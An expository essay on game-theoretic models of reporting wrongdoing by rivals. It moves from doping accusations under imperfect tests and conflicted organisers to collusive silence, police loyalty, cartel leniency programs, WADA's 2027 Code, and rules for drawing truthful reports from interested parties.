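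Even within the workable range, accusations become weak evidence. At the lowest workable punishment for s = 0.8, a doped loser is right about the winner 51% of the time and a clean loser would be right 40% of the time. With P at 1.5, losers accuse 16.5% of doped winners and 11.2% of clean ones, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. Asking losers still helps a little, reducing doping from 28% to 24% and the share of contests with a test from 16.8% to 13.1%.

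The refutation penalty F also has to be set more carefully than in the basic game, where any value above k works. With the earlier values of R = 0.1 and F = 0.5, the threshold for accusing is 83%, and no doped loser in the s = 0.8 example comes close to it. A penalty meant to deter false accusations would therefore deter the only people with anything to report.

This is probably the most damaging change for applying the result outside sport. A bribe may improve a company's chance of winning a contract without guaranteeing it, so a company that paid one and lost can't rule out that the winner simply made a better offer.

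### When tests make mistakes

Now let doping guarantee a win over a clean athlete again, but let tests err. A loser who is thinking of accusing the winner then cares about the chance of a positive test, which is no longer the same as the chance that the winner doped. If the loser believes in the winner's guilt with probability q, tests catch a share d of doped winners, and they wrongly flag a share f of clean ones, the chance of a positive result is

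qd + (1 − q)f.

Accusing pays if this exceeds F/(R + F), or 83% with the earlier numbers.

Missed violations discourage losers who know the truth from making accusations. For a doped loser q is 1, so the chance of a positive test is d. If tests catch only 80% of doped winners, even a loser who is certain of the winner's guilt stays silent, because one true accusation in five would end in a penalty. The authority can persuade these losers to accuse by lowering the penalty or raising the reward, but either change also makes guessing more attractive.

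False positives make guessing even more attractive. If a clean loser is 29% sure that the winner doped, and tests catch 60% of doped winners, a guess succeeds 17% of the time when tests never flag a clean winner, but 39% of the time when they flag 30% of clean winners. In the second case, the authority must set the threshold between 39% and 60% to separate guessers from those who know, whereas with perfect tests it could set it anywhere between 29% and 100%.

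The scheme can survive moderate errors. Suppose tests catch 90% of doped winners and flag 5% of clean ones, with k at 0.4, P at 5, R at 0.1 and F at 0.5. A doped loser's accusation succeeds 90% of the time and a clean loser's would succeed 32%, so the 83% threshold still separates them. Athletes dope 19% of the time instead of 17%, still below the 23% in the inspection game with the same tests. Berentsen and colleagues prove more generally that, with imperfect tests, the separating equilibrium exists if a doped loser still expects to gain from accusing and the punishment is heavy enough.

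The model's controller counts every positive test as a success, whether or not the winner doped. In the inspection game, a test that wrongly flags fewer clean athletes therefore leads to more doping, because the controller has less to gain from testing and athletes take advantage of its weaker incentive. A controller that also wanted to avoid convicting clean athletes would behave differently.

An authority can rarely reduce both kinds of error at once without a better test. Berentsen (2002), in *The Economics of Doping*, gives an example from cycling. Laboratories could not yet tell injected EPO, a hormone that raises the red blood cell count, from the body's own, so the sport's governing body measured the share of red cells in riders' blood and barred men above 50% and women above 47% from racing. A lower limit would have caught more EPO users but also barred more riders whose share was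 naturally high.

### When the accusation itself pays

In the basic game, the loser gains only if a test confirms the accusation. In practice, the loser may gain sooner, for instance if a sponsor drops the accused winner and signs the runner-up before the test result arrives. This competitive benefit, B, lowers the accusation threshold to (F − B)/(R + F) when reporting costs nothing.

With R at 0.1 and F at 0.5, a benefit of 0.4 cuts the threshold from 83% to about 17%. If athletes still doped 17% of the time, clean losers would be 29% sure of the winner's guilt, which is above the new threshold, so they would accuse too. Every loser would then accuse every winner, and the controller would learn no more from an accusation than from the result of the contest.

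Athletes would dope less than that, though, because accused winners face tests. Berentsen and colleagues do not model this benefit, but solving their game with B at 0.4 and P at 5 gives a stable outcome in which athletes dope only about 9% of the time. All doped losers and about 5% of clean losers accuse the winner. Doping falls because a cheat who beats a clean opponent is no longer safe from accusation.

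A selfish motive can therefore improve deterrence while making accusations less reliable. About 70% of the accusations in this outcome fall on clean winners, compared with none in the basic game, and tests rise from 2.9% to 5.4% of contests. The controller acts on these accusations only because it collects F for each false one, which more than covers the cost of the test. If the penalty were a damaged reputation instead of a fine, the controller would not test on accusations that are right only 30% of the time. The model also assumes that a clean winner loses nothing by being accused, which is hard to reconcile with the accuser's benefit if the accuser gains by taking the winner's sponsor.

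A loser who inherits a disqualified winner's prize gains only if the test is positive, so inheritance adds to the confirmation reward. If the loser receives the prize of 1 as well as the 0.1 from the controller, the threshold falls from 83% to 31%. That is just above a clean loser's 29% belief, so a guess would still not be worthwhile if the doping rate stayed the same. But doped losers can now inherit too, which makes doping more attractive. The doping rate rises to 20% and a clean loser's belief to 34%, which is enough to make a guess worthwhile. Raising F from 0.5 to 0.6 would put the threshold back above that belief, though doping would stay at 20%.

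In his earlier paper, Berentsen studied inheritance, where one of two athletes wins the contest if the other tests positive. He found that testing can create a reason for a very weak athlete to dope, because the athlete could win if the favourite is disqualified.

The rule also has advantages. Curry and Mongrain find in *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* that giving the first prize to the best performer who did not cheat reduces the monitoring needed to keep competitors honest, because a clean athlete who loses to a cheat may still receive the prize. Under their version, a doped loser inherits nothing and so has no extra temptation to dope. In the example, the doping rate would stay at 17% and clean losers would still keep quiet, but by a narrow margin. But the authority would have to examine the loser before handing over the prize, and a doped loser would report the winner only if that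 examination carried no risk of punishment.

### When the controller does not want to find violations

The controller in these games gains from every cheat it catches, but a sports federation that depends on ticket sales, sponsors and television may not. *Nobody's Innocent* (Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp, 2016) adds a customer to the inspection game, who stands for spectators, sponsors and the media. The athlete decides whether to dope, and the organiser decides whether to test without knowing what the athlete did. The customer then stays or leaves. The customer can see only whether there was a scandal, which occurs when the organiser tests a doped athlete, and so cannot tell undetected doping from clean sport.

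These are the organiser's payoffs in their numerical example, where customers stay unless there is a scandal.

| Organiser's choice | Athlete doped | Athlete clean |
|---|---|---|
| Test, and customers stay even after a scandal | 8 | 6 |
| Test, and customers leave after a scandal | 4 | 6 |
| Do not test | 5 | 7 |

If customers always stay, the organiser prefers to test doped athletes and leave clean ones alone. As before, the organiser tests some of the time and athletes dope in 25% of cases. If customers leave after a scandal, the organiser gets 4 from catching a doped athlete and 5 from looking away. Customers' willingness to punish doping therefore leads the organiser never to test, so all athletes dope and there are no scandals.

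Heavier punishments for athletes cannot change this, because no athlete is ever punished. If customers realize that a lack of scandals may mean a lack of testing, doping falls from 100% to about 59%, but that is still more than twice the rate with customers who don't care.

The same motive would undermine the reporting game. Suppose the controller loses customers worth L when it confirms a violation. It then earns 1 − k − R − L from testing a winner who is certainly guilty, or 0.5 − L with the earlier numbers. If L exceeds 0.5, the controller ignores even accusations it knows are true, so doped losers have no reason to make them, however much they know.

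Cycling offers some support for the assumption about customers. Buechel and colleagues describe how German public television stopped its live coverage of the 2007 Tour de France when a German rider was caught doping. It later resumed coverage, but its market share fell from 13% in 2008 to about 9% in 2009, and it stopped showing the race in 2012. Two team sponsors, Phonak and Gerolsteiner, also quit after their riders' cases. This shows that scandals cost organisers money, but not that organisers test less as a result. The evidence for that is weaker, such as a report that the international federations for football, tennis and cycling had refused to adopt the World Anti-Doping Code, a common set of rules for testing.

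One proposed remedy is to tell customers about negative tests as well as positive ones. Customers could then leave an event that does no testing, which makes an outcome without doping possible. In the example, the organiser tests clean athletes as long as customers leave an untested event at least a quarter of the time. But the outcome in which everyone dopes and nobody tests also remains possible. Transparency solves the problem only if customers insist on proof, and in the model their threat to leave an untested event isn't credible, because they enjoy any event without a scandal.

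Buechel and colleagues model anti-doping agencies and event organisers as one player, arguing that the agencies are not independent and need the organisers' cooperation. Handing the agencies' job to the police and courts, which do not lose money when fans leave, would remove the conflict of interest if they could investigate without the organisers' help.

### When there are many athletes

Because most races have more than one loser, Berentsen and colleagues suggest addressing the problem caused by imperfectly effective doping by testing the winner only if two or more losers accuse them. They do not work the idea out, but a rough calculation shows why it might help. In the example with s at 0.8 and P at 1.5, the controller believes that 35% of winners doped, and one accusation raises this to 44%. A second accusation would raise it to about 54% if it carried the same weight independently of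 the first.

Two accusations are also harder to obtain than one. If only doped losers accuse, both losers must have doped, and at a doping rate of 17% that happens less than 3% of the time in a three-person race. A doped winner would face a much smaller risk of punishment than if one accusation were enough, so the punishment would have to be heavier to have the same effect. The two accusations also probably wouldn't be independent, since both losers are judging the same winning performance.

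Adding more athletes to the model also changes who dopes. Haugen, Nepusz and Petróczi (2013), in *The Multi-Player Performance-Enhancing Drug Game*, study a contest with a prize for every rank, a fixed chance of being caught, and no accusations. Doped athletes take the top places in random order, and clean athletes share the rest. If all athletes face the same expected penalty and prizes fall by equal steps from one rank to the next, either everyone dopes or nobody does.

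An example with three athletes and prizes of 2, 1 and 0 shows why. If both rivals are clean, an athlete gets 1 on average by staying clean and 2 by doping. If both rivals dope, the athlete gets 0 by staying clean and 1 by doping. The gain from doping is 1 in both cases, and also when only one rival dopes. Each athlete therefore dopes if the expected penalty is below 1 and stays clean if it is above 1, whatever the rivals do.

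Now suppose the winner takes a single prize of 3. Doping gains an athlete 2 if both rivals are clean, 1.5 if one of them dopes and 1 if both do. With an expected penalty of 1.7, one athlete dopes and the other two stay clean, while with a penalty of 1.2, two athletes dope. Athletes may also randomize between doping and staying clean, so the authority can no longer predict the amount of doping from the penalty alone.

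Haugen and colleagues show that this uncertain range widens as more athletes compete. With a single prize of 1, it covers penalties from 1/3 to 2/3 for three athletes and from 1/10 to 9/10 for ten. They therefore warn against basing rules on two-player models.

The warning also applies to accusations. If only one athlete in a race dopes, that athlete wins, and there is no doped loser to report the winner. The clean losers may suspect the winner, but they have no private knowledge to offer the controller. Losers' reports would be most reliable in races where nearly everyone doped, but a controller needs them least in those races.

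## Why rivals stay silent about each other

In the doping game, two athletes compete once, so a loser who reports the winner has nothing to fear from that winner later. Most rivals compete repeatedly. A construction company that reports a competitor for bribing an official this year may bid against it next year, and the competitor may know about bribes the first company paid. Both may then prefer collusive silence, a usually unspoken arrangement in which rivals do not report each other because each fears a report in return.

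### Silence as a repeated game

Suppose each of two rivals can prove that the other breaks the rules. A rival that reports gains G once, perhaps by winning a contract while the other is under investigation. The other then retaliates, which costs the reporter L in every later period. Let δ be the weight a rival gives to the next period relative to the present one. If δ is 0.9, a loss of 1 next year counts as 0.9 today, and a loss of 1 the year after counts as 0.81. The later losses add up to

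δL + δ²L + δ³L + … = δL/(1 − δ).

Silence holds if G is no larger than this total:

G ≤ δL/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ G/(G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 3, silence holds once δ reaches 10/13, or about 0.77.

| Weight on the next period (δ) | Total cost of retaliation | What a rival with G = 10 does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | Reports |
| 0.7 | 7 | Reports |
| 0.8 | 12 | Stays silent |
| 0.9 | 27 | Stays silent |

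The weight δ is the company's patience multiplied by the chance that the two rivals will still be competing. A company that values next year's income at 95% of this year's, and sees an 80% chance of meeting the same rival again, has a δ of 0.76 and reports. If the chance of meeting again is 85%, δ is about 0.81 and the company stays silent. Retaliation is part of the reporting cost, c, in the accusation threshold.

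The threat of retaliation is believable because a company has no silence left to protect once its rival has reported it. Patience makes lasting silence possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each rival expects the other to report next week, both have reason to report today, however patient they are.

When rivals stay silent about each other for fear of retaliation, an outsider cannot tell from the lack of accusations whether everyone is clean or everyone is guilty. The few accusations made will tend to target competitors who cannot retaliate, such as newcomers who know nobody's secrets.

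### What makes silence last

Retaliation works best between rivals with similar amounts to hide. If one of them would lose only 1 per period instead of 3, it stays silent only if its δ is at least 0.91. The rival with less to hide is therefore likely to report first. It may also know less, because those who took part in a shared scheme often have the best evidence of it.

Mutual silence can break down if rivals know when their competition will end. In the last period, neither has to fear later retaliation, so both report. Each then has nothing to lose by reporting one period earlier, and the same reasoning works back to the start. People rarely know the end date exactly, but an athlete about to retire or a company about to leave a market has less reason to keep quiet than a rival who expects to compete for decades.

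A larger group makes silence harder in two ways and easier in one. Everyone who knows has to stay silent, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who won't. If each rival has a 95% chance of being patient enough, two rivals will both stay silent 90% of the time, but twenty will all do so only 36% of the time. An anonymous reporter is also harder to identify in a larger group. If the victim has only a 50% chance of identifying the reporter, the expected loss falls from 3 to 1.5 per period and the lowest δ that supports silence rises to 0.87. But Konrad's dispersion effect makes G smaller in a larger group, which makes silence easier. On balance, silence is probably easier in small groups, but this does not follow from the model.

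A scandal can also hurt the whole industry, including the reporter, so even a rival with nothing to hide may have a reason to protect a cheat. If the reporter loses 4 because customers turn away from everyone, its gain from reporting drops from 10 to 6, and silence holds once δ reaches 0.67. If it would lose more than 10, it stays quiet even without any threat from its rival. When German television withdrew from the Tour de France, for example, clean riders lost publicity along with doped ones.

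### Why innocent colleagues protect guilty ones

In *Why Do Good Cops Defend Bad Cops?*, Benoit and Dubra (2004) look for another reason by studying why law-abiding police officers defend colleagues who have broken the law. As Berentsen and colleagues describe the model, a police union may do best to make its members' testimony uninformative. Officers then go beyond silence and always testify that an accused colleague behaved lawfully.

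Innocent officers may accept a rule of defending every accused colleague because they could be falsely accused themselves. In an invented example, 40 of 100 accused officers are guilty, and a court convicts only if it puts the probability of guilt at 60% or more. If colleagues defend everyone, the court learns nothing from their testimony, so its estimate stays at 40% and it convicts nobody. If colleagues instead testify honestly but make mistakes, incriminating 80% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent, the court hears damaging testimony against 32 guilty officers and 6 innocent ones, and convicts all 38. An accused innocent officer's risk of conviction rises from zero to 10%, so even innocent officers would vote to defend everyone.

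The calculation changes if the other evidence is strong. If 70 of the 100 are guilty, the court would convict all 100 unless colleagues gave useful testimony. Honest testimony would reduce the number of innocent people convicted from 30 to 3. Blanket defence therefore benefits the group only while outsiders have little evidence of their own. London Business School's *What the blue wall of silence means for police reform* describes a case consistent with this. At the trial of Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis officer whom a bystander filmed kneeling on George Floyd, the police chief acknowledged that Chauvin had acted wrongly. One famous case is weak support, though, and the numerical example ignores the extra misconduct that a guaranteed defence would encourage.

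Silence breaks down in the doping game mainly because a losing athlete decides alone after the contest, when reporting a doped winner earns the reward R. The union, by contrast, chooses a rule before any case arises, and its members follow it. Berentsen and colleagues identify this as the difference between the two models.

With a punishment P of 5, athletes in that game do better when losers report, so they would not want a rule of silence even if they could enforce one. L is therefore negative, and the threat of continued reporting would not deter anyone from breaking the silence. This depends on the heavy punishment. With P at 3.3, reporting slightly increases doping, and athletes expect payoffs of about 0.381 with reports and 0.387 without. L is then about 0.006, so a doped loser would report for a reward of 0.1 unless δ were at least 0.94.

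Honest reports carry no risk of wrongful conviction for a clean athlete in the basic doping game, but police officers and courts make mistakes. Officers also gain less from a colleague's conviction than an athlete might from a rival's, because they are not competing for a single prize.

Witnesses may also fear what their testimony will reveal about themselves. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models this problem in Britain's National Health Service. When someone reports a serious failing, colleagues decide whether to back the report, stay out of it or build a case against the reporter. Backing it means giving evidence, which exposes the witness's own conduct to investigators. If the failing is widespread, almost any witness may have lapses of their own to explain.

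In Ercole's model, colleagues back a report only if the failing is severe enough to outweigh three deterrents: the effort of supporting the report, the risk of incriminating themselves, and the loss they expect if management rejects it. As an invented example, suppose these deterrents equal 1, 2 and 2, and each unit of severity brings a supporter one unit of benefit if management upholds the report. Colleagues then back the report only when severity exceeds 5. An amnesty that removed the risk of self-incrimination would lower this threshold to 3, but protecting the original whistleblower from dismissal would leave it unchanged. The model is theoretical and concerns colleagues rather than competitors, but it suggests that protecting the first person to report may not lead a second to come forward.

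### What athletes say and do

Erickson, Backhouse and Patterson (2019), in *Blowing the whistle on doping in sport through evidence-informed policy making*, studied decisions about whether to report doping for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the anti-doping rules for most sports. They interviewed international-level athletes and coaches in the United States and Britain, as well as people who had reported doping, and then ran a survey. Athletes and coaches generally felt responsible for reporting doping and said they intended to report it. But they did not feel their sports encouraged this, and they were unsure which organisations to trust or whether anyone acted on tips. They also worried about their own careers and finances, and about being responsible for ending someone else's career.

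Some of these reasons have little to do with collusion. Most participants had never heard of WADA's whistleblower programme, and some, like the clean loser in the doping game, feared accusing an athlete who had done nothing wrong. Reporting channels were also not available everywhere. Erickson and colleagues found them at 26 of 35 international sports federations but at only 24 of 141 national anti-doping organisations.

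Loyalty seems to influence an athlete's decision to report doping more than official duty does. Erickson and colleagues summarise earlier research with student-athletes, which found that the athlete's relationship with the person who doped mattered more than any obligation to an organisation. They describe a conflict between fairness, which favours reporting the cheat, and loyalty, which favours protecting a team-mate. An unwritten code of silence strengthens the motive to protect the team-mate, because an athlete who speaks up may lose the whole team's trust.

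Researchers writing in The Conversation interviewed three people who had exposed doping in elite sport, and describe emotional, financial and personal harm that lasted long after the whistleblowers came forward. Athletes seldom dope in front of others, so these witnesses often had to piece together a series of incidents before deciding whether they had seen a violation. They then had to choose whom to tell, and sometimes they were reporting someone they knew well.

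The best-known case is Yulia Stepanova, a Russian runner who, with her husband Vitaly Stepanov, exposed systematic doping in Russian athletics. According to another article in The Conversation, they moved to a new country for their safety, her former coach called her a traitor, and she could not compete at the 2016 Olympics. The same article reports that British athletes who speak out have reason to fear isolation, the loss of lottery funding and the loss of any chance of a coaching job. The International Olympic Committee said it was not responsible for the Stepanovs' safety, and Erickson and colleagues link this statement to concern that others would be deterred from speaking out.

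This evidence supports a high reporting cost better than it supports the pure repeated game. The costs came from team-mates, coaches, officials and funders, and many would be as high for a clean athlete as for a doped one. The three interviewees had all decided to report, so their accounts cannot show how many others kept quiet for the same reasons. Stated intentions are also a poor guide to behaviour, since people risk nothing by telling a researcher they would report a cheat.

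Edward Bird and Gert Wagner proposed in 1997 that athletes do much of the enforcement of doping rules themselves. In *Sport as a Common Property Resource*, they compared clean sport to a shared fishery or pasture, which each user can damage for private gain. Communities sometimes protect such resources through their own rules and mutual monitoring. Bird and Wagner wanted athletes to keep a diary of the drugs they took, with fellow athletes helping to enforce honesty. Taking an undeclared drug would break the rules, so disputes over which substances to ban would give way to the simpler question of whether an athlete had disclosed a drug.

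The proposal would work best if athletes came to think less of a colleague who hid doping than of one who reported it. Loyalty to the group would then discourage athletes from staying silent instead of from reporting. Erickson and colleagues' findings suggest that many athletes already accept the principle but expect others to punish them for acting on it. Monitoring by fellow competitors also brings back the problem of false accusations, since the people checking the diaries would be competing for the same medals.

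### How leniency breaks silence

Competition authorities face collusive silence in cartels, whose members agree to keep prices high. Each member has evidence against the others, but giving it to the authority would also prove its own guilt. Leniency programs address this by reducing or canceling the punishment for a member that reports the others.

An invented cartel shows how this changes the incentives. Two firms each earn 10 per period while they fix prices and 4 when they compete. A firm that secretly undercuts its partner earns 18 for one period, and the two compete from then on. In each period that they fix prices, the authority has a 10% chance of discovering the cartel and fining each firm 20, so each expects to lose 2 per period to fines. For simplicity, a convicted cartel can start again.

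| Rule | Lowest δ at which the cartel survives |
|---|---|
| No fines | 0.57 |
| Fines without leniency | 0.67 |
| Immunity for a firm that reports | 0.71 |
| Immunity plus a reward equal to the partner's fine | 0.88 |

Without leniency, a firm that undercuts its partner still risks a fine for that period. With immunity, it can cut its price and report the cartel on the same day, avoiding that risk. A reward for reporting makes betrayal much more attractive, so only very patient firms can then trust each other. Giancarlo Spagnolo's work in the early 2000s developed this argument for using leniency to stop cartels from forming.

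Leniency also makes firms afraid of each other. If only the first to report gets immunity, each firm has to consider whether its partner is about to report. Suppose the cartel's future is worth 15 to each firm and the fine is 60. If both firms rush to report, each has an even chance of being first and expects to lose 30. A silent firm whose partner reports loses 60. Silence is worthwhile only if the chance that the partner will report is below one third. If the fine is 180, that limit falls to one seventh. A heavy fine can therefore break up a cartel that the authority would never have found, because each firm knows that the fine gives the other more reason to report first.

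Massimo Motta and Michele Polo (2003) studied leniency for firms that cooperate after an investigation has opened. Such leniency makes convictions easier but can also make cartels cheaper to run. Suppose the authority investigates 20% of the time, convicts in half of those cases and imposes a fine of 60. A firm expects to pay 6 per period. If the authority offers every firm under investigation a reduced fine of 20 in return for evidence, firms accept, because otherwise they would expect to pay 30. Every investigation now succeeds, but a firm's expected fine falls to 4 per period. Motta and Polo found that accepting lower fines in return for more convictions can still be worthwhile for an authority with few investigators. Berentsen and colleagues point out that these reports help to finish an investigation, whereas the loser's report in their game leads to a test.

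### Leniency in the laboratory

Jose Apesteguia, Martin Dufwenberg and Reinhard Selten tested these ideas in *Blowing the Whistle* (2007). Participants acted as sellers in three-firm markets that each ran only once. They could form a cartel and discuss prices, then set their own prices and decide whether to report the cartel. The experimenters compared fines alone, fines with leniency, fines with a bonus for reporting, and a version without cartels. Leniency led to fewer cartels and lower prices than fines alone. The bonus brought no further improvement, although in theory it should have made reporting more attractive.

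A one-time market leaves out the fear of later retaliation, which is central to collusive silence. *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), by Maria Bigoni, Sven-Olof Fridolfsson, Chloé Le Coq and Spagnolo, reports an experiment in which pairs of participants set prices over many periods. Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in those that formed. Participants sometimes reported a partner who had undercut them, even though they would be fined too. The simple repeated game does not predict this willingness to lose money to punish a betrayal.

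Adding leniency deterred more cartels from forming, but those that did form were more stable. When the experimenters also rewarded informers, participants reported cartels systematically and prices finally fell. The earlier experiment's bonus result was different, probably partly because the designs differed, so neither result is a safe general estimate of the effect of rewards.

In *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015), the same four researchers found that a high fine combined with leniency strongly deterred cartels, even when the authority had no chance of discovering one by itself. This fits the panic example, in which participants fear their partners more than the authority. But students who meet in a laboratory have less reason to trust each other than executives who have worked together for years, so the effect may be weaker in established cartels.

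### When leniency helps the conspirators

The stability of the surviving cartels suggests a serious objection to leniency, which is that conspirators can use it to punish a partner who breaks their agreement. Without leniency, a firm that reports a price-cutter has to pay its own fine of 20, so a selfish firm would not report. Immunity removes that fine, so each firm can credibly threaten to report any price cut. This threat helps to enforce the agreement that leniency was meant to break.

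*Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions* (Buccirossi and Spagnolo, 2006) shows how the threat of being reported can support even a single corrupt deal between strangers. A company bribes an official, who then decides whether to award the promised contract or just keep the money. The official can cheat safely if reporting the bribe would bring the company a heavy fine, but has reason to keep the bargain if the company can report without punishment. Because the law makes this threat credible, the company doesn't need a long relationship with the official.

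In a cartel, the price-cutter can defeat this threat by reporting first and taking the immunity. The threat is stronger when the betrayed partner can still obtain leniency after seeing what happened, as the company can in the bribery example. Partial leniency, or immunity without a reward, may therefore be worse than no leniency in some corrupt exchanges. A large enough reward would prevent these exchanges, because the company would report the official even after receiving the contract.

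### The anti-doping version

WADA's rules allow leniency for "substantial assistance", meaning information that helps authorities discover or prove another person's violation. Under the 2021 Code, in force until the end of 2026, an anti-doping organisation can normally suspend up to three-quarters of a ban. A four-year ban can fall to one year, and someone facing a lifetime ban must normally serve at least eight years. According to The Conversation, the authorities cut British sprinter Bernice Wilson's proposed ban from 40 months to 10 after she gave information about her coach, who received a lifetime ban.

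World Gymnastics reports that WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* will replace these rules on 1 January 2027. The new code keeps the three-quarters limit. When deciding on the reduction, organisations will measure the value of the help in months or years instead of as a percentage of the ban, and will no longer weigh the seriousness of the informer's own offence. Information about schemes that are hard to detect, involve several athletes or harm minors will count for more. The informer must continue to cooperate or serve the original ban.

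The new Code also rewards useful information that falls short of substantial assistance. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide* describes this as a lower threshold for leniency, with a reduction of up to 15%, or about seven months of a four-year ban. The guide also describes a plan to stop requiring anti-doping organisations to reveal confidential sources to WADA during its investigations, which would make it harder for a rival to identify and punish an informant.

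Retaliation is an offence. The Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 10*, New Zealand's version of the 2027 rules, sets a ban of two years to life for discouraging a report or retaliating against one. This could deter threats from another athlete or a coach, but much of what whistleblowers describe is harder to prove, such as friends who stop calling or a coaching job that never comes.

These reductions help most after an athlete has been caught, when they resemble the leniency that Motta and Polo studied. An athlete whom nobody suspects still has much to lose by coming forward. Under the 2027 Code, voluntarily admitting a violation can halve a four-year ban, and substantial assistance can then suspend up to three-quarters of the remaining two years. That still leaves a ban of at least six months, and the athlete also loses any results that the violation disqualifies. In the doping game,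 even a small risk of punishment was enough to silence a doped loser. WADA can agree to impose no ban, but only in exceptional circumstances, so an undetected doper cannot count on it when deciding whether to report a rival.

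## Rules that draw truthful reports from interested rivals

Smaller prize spreads, decoupled damages and leniency change what a rival stands to gain or lose by reporting. An authority can also change what evidence it asks for, how strongly it reacts to a report, and which rivals it asks. None of these rules makes rivals less self-interested, and each can fail.

### Evidence that anyone can check

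USADA could check Trevor Graham's syringe without trusting him. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies what happens when the decision-maker can verify all the evidence presented. Interested parties in the model can therefore withhold what they know, but they cannot lie.

If only one party has information, the decision-maker needs to be sceptical. Suppose a regulator asks a company for the results of its last three safety tests, which the company can withhold but can't forge. A company with no failures shows its results. A company with one failure then does the same, since the regulator would otherwise take it for a company with two or three. A company with two failures shows its results for the same reason, so only companies that failed every test refuse. The regulator can treat a refusal as an admission that the company failed all three, but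 only if it knows that the results exist and which way the company wants to mislead it.

A rival with opposed interests can partly replace the regulator's scepticism. The company will show the tests it passed, and the rival will show the one it failed. Because one of them benefits from revealing each result, even a regulator that infers nothing from silence will see them all. Milgrom and Roberts find that sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or even eliminate the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. In other settings, the decision-maker needs both competing informants and its own scepticism.

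Rivals' interests sometimes align. If both companies failed the same test, neither wants to raise the subject, and competition produces the collusive silence described in the previous section. A sceptical regulator might still notice that neither company has shown its results, but a trusting one would learn nothing.

Missing records cause a different problem, because they leave some innocent competitors unable to prove their innocence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 competitors are guilty. If every innocent competitor can prove its innocence, only the guilty fail to do so. If a fifth of the innocent never kept the necessary records, 180 innocent competitors also lack proof, and only 36% of those without it are guilty. Rivals who could prove guilt in half of the guilty cases would expose 50 competitors, leaving 50 guilty ones among the 230 who are not exposed and cannot prove their innocence.

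The most important assumption is that nobody can lie. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* models two senders with opposed interests and shows that when they can misreport, their opposition is no longer enough to bring out the whole truth. A clean athlete who lost to a doped one suspects doping but has no sample to send. Checkable evidence therefore works best for violations that leave records or physical traces that a rival can obtain.

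### Penalties for accusations that prove false

When a rival has only a suspicion, the authority can make it pay for being wrong. With a confirmation reward (R) of 2, a reporting cost (c) of 1 and a competitive benefit (B) of 3, the accusation threshold is

q* = (F + 1 − 3) / (2 + F) = (F − 2) / (F + 2).

Raising the refutation penalty, F, from 6 to 14 lifts the threshold for reporting from 50% to 75%. This deters a rival that is 55% sure of a violation from reporting it, but it also deters one that is 70% sure and has good grounds.

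Suppose 300 rivals each suspect a different competitor. A hundred are 55% sure, a hundred are 70% sure and a hundred are 90% sure, and each group is right as often as it expects to be. With the lower penalty, all 300 report and 215 are right. With the higher penalty, only the last hundred report and 90 are right. The higher penalty raises the share of reports that are true from 72% to 90%, but it deters 125 true reports along with 75 false ones.

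That exchange is worthwhile only when investigations are expensive. If finding a violation is worth 1 and an investigation costs 0.3, the authority gains 125 from investigating all 300 reports and only 60 from investigating the best hundred. If an investigation costs 0.8, the authority loses 25 by investigating all the reports and gains 10 by investigating the best hundred. Heavy penalties therefore suit an authority that has few investigators or whose investigations do great harm to the innocent, but not one that can check reports cheaply.

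The authority rarely knows how much a rival gains from the accusation itself, and raising the reward along with the penalty can help with this too. With the original R of 2 and F of 6, increasing B from 3 to 7 made a rival accuse everybody. If R is 20 and F is 24, the same increase lowers the threshold only from 50% to 41%. The larger stakes make the outcome of the investigation matter more to the rival than the publicity does.

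Using rewards and penalties to draw truthful reports has limits. Somebody has to pay the reward, a small company may be unable to risk the penalty, and a very large one may treat it as an ordinary business expense.

The rules must also distinguish refuted accusations from unproven ones. In the doping game, even a loser who was certain of the winner's guilt could stay silent because tests missed some violations. An authority can avoid this by applying F only when investigators establish that the accused competitor did nothing wrong.

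### When a second accuser adds evidence

An authority that can neither check a claim directly nor penalise the person who made it might wait for a second accuser. In the running example, one accusation multiplies the odds of guilt by 18, which raises the probability from 10% to 67%. A second, independent accusation multiplies the odds by 18 again and raises the probability to 97%.

Independence here means that one rival's accusation makes the other's no more likely once we know whether the accused is guilty. If the second rival just repeats the first, its accusation adds no information and the probability stays at 67%. The same is true if both rivals heard one rumour from the same former employee, and it would be true of ten accusations with a single origin.

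Accusers can also affect each other through their expectations. Lee and Suen (2020), in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, model accusations of sexual misconduct that no physical evidence supports. The accused is either guilty, and may harm one person in each of two periods, or innocent, and may face a person with a grudge (a "libeller") in each period. Victims and libellers lose the same amount by reporting and gain the same amount from an arrest. They differ only in their expectations. Because many offenders repeat their crimes, victims consider a second victim more likely than libellers consider a second libeller.

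Lee and Suen analyze an equilibrium in which the authority arrests someone only after two accusations. Each potential accuser is tempted to wait, since a lone accuser bears the burden of reporting without securing an arrest. But speaking first also encourages anyone else to follow, because a second accusation is certain to lead to an arrest. This encouragement is worth more to someone who expects there to be another potential accuser, and victims have more reason than libellers to expect one. Victims are therefore more likely to speak first, which makes an accusation informative even though both groups have the same payoffs.

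Their equations give a rough size for this effect. Suppose a victim believes there is a 60% chance that another victim exists, and a libeller believes there is a 20% chance that another libeller exists. Suppose also that waiting changes neither costs nor benefits, and that victims of the guilty are as common as libellers of the innocent. If nobody has accused the person yet, about 45% of victims and 17% of libellers report at once.

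| What the authority has heard | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the prior) | 10% |
| One prompt accusation | 19% |
| A prompt accusation, then a delayed one | 37% |
| Two prompt accusations | 47% |

The delayed accusation is weaker evidence because libellers wait more often than victims do. Lee and Suen conclude that the public is right to give delayed accusations less credit, even though many come from real victims. In the example, this equilibrium exists only if the authority's threshold for acting is a probability of guilt between 19% and 37%. A stricter authority would ignore a delayed second accusation, so people would have no reason to make one.

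Among competitors, this suggests giving more weight to the first company to report a violation than to those that join once an investigation looks likely. However, the argument is weaker here because it depends on accusers gaining equally, and a rival that stands to gain a large competitive advantage might be the first to accuse an innocent competitor. Fear of retaliation can also make a truthful rival wait.

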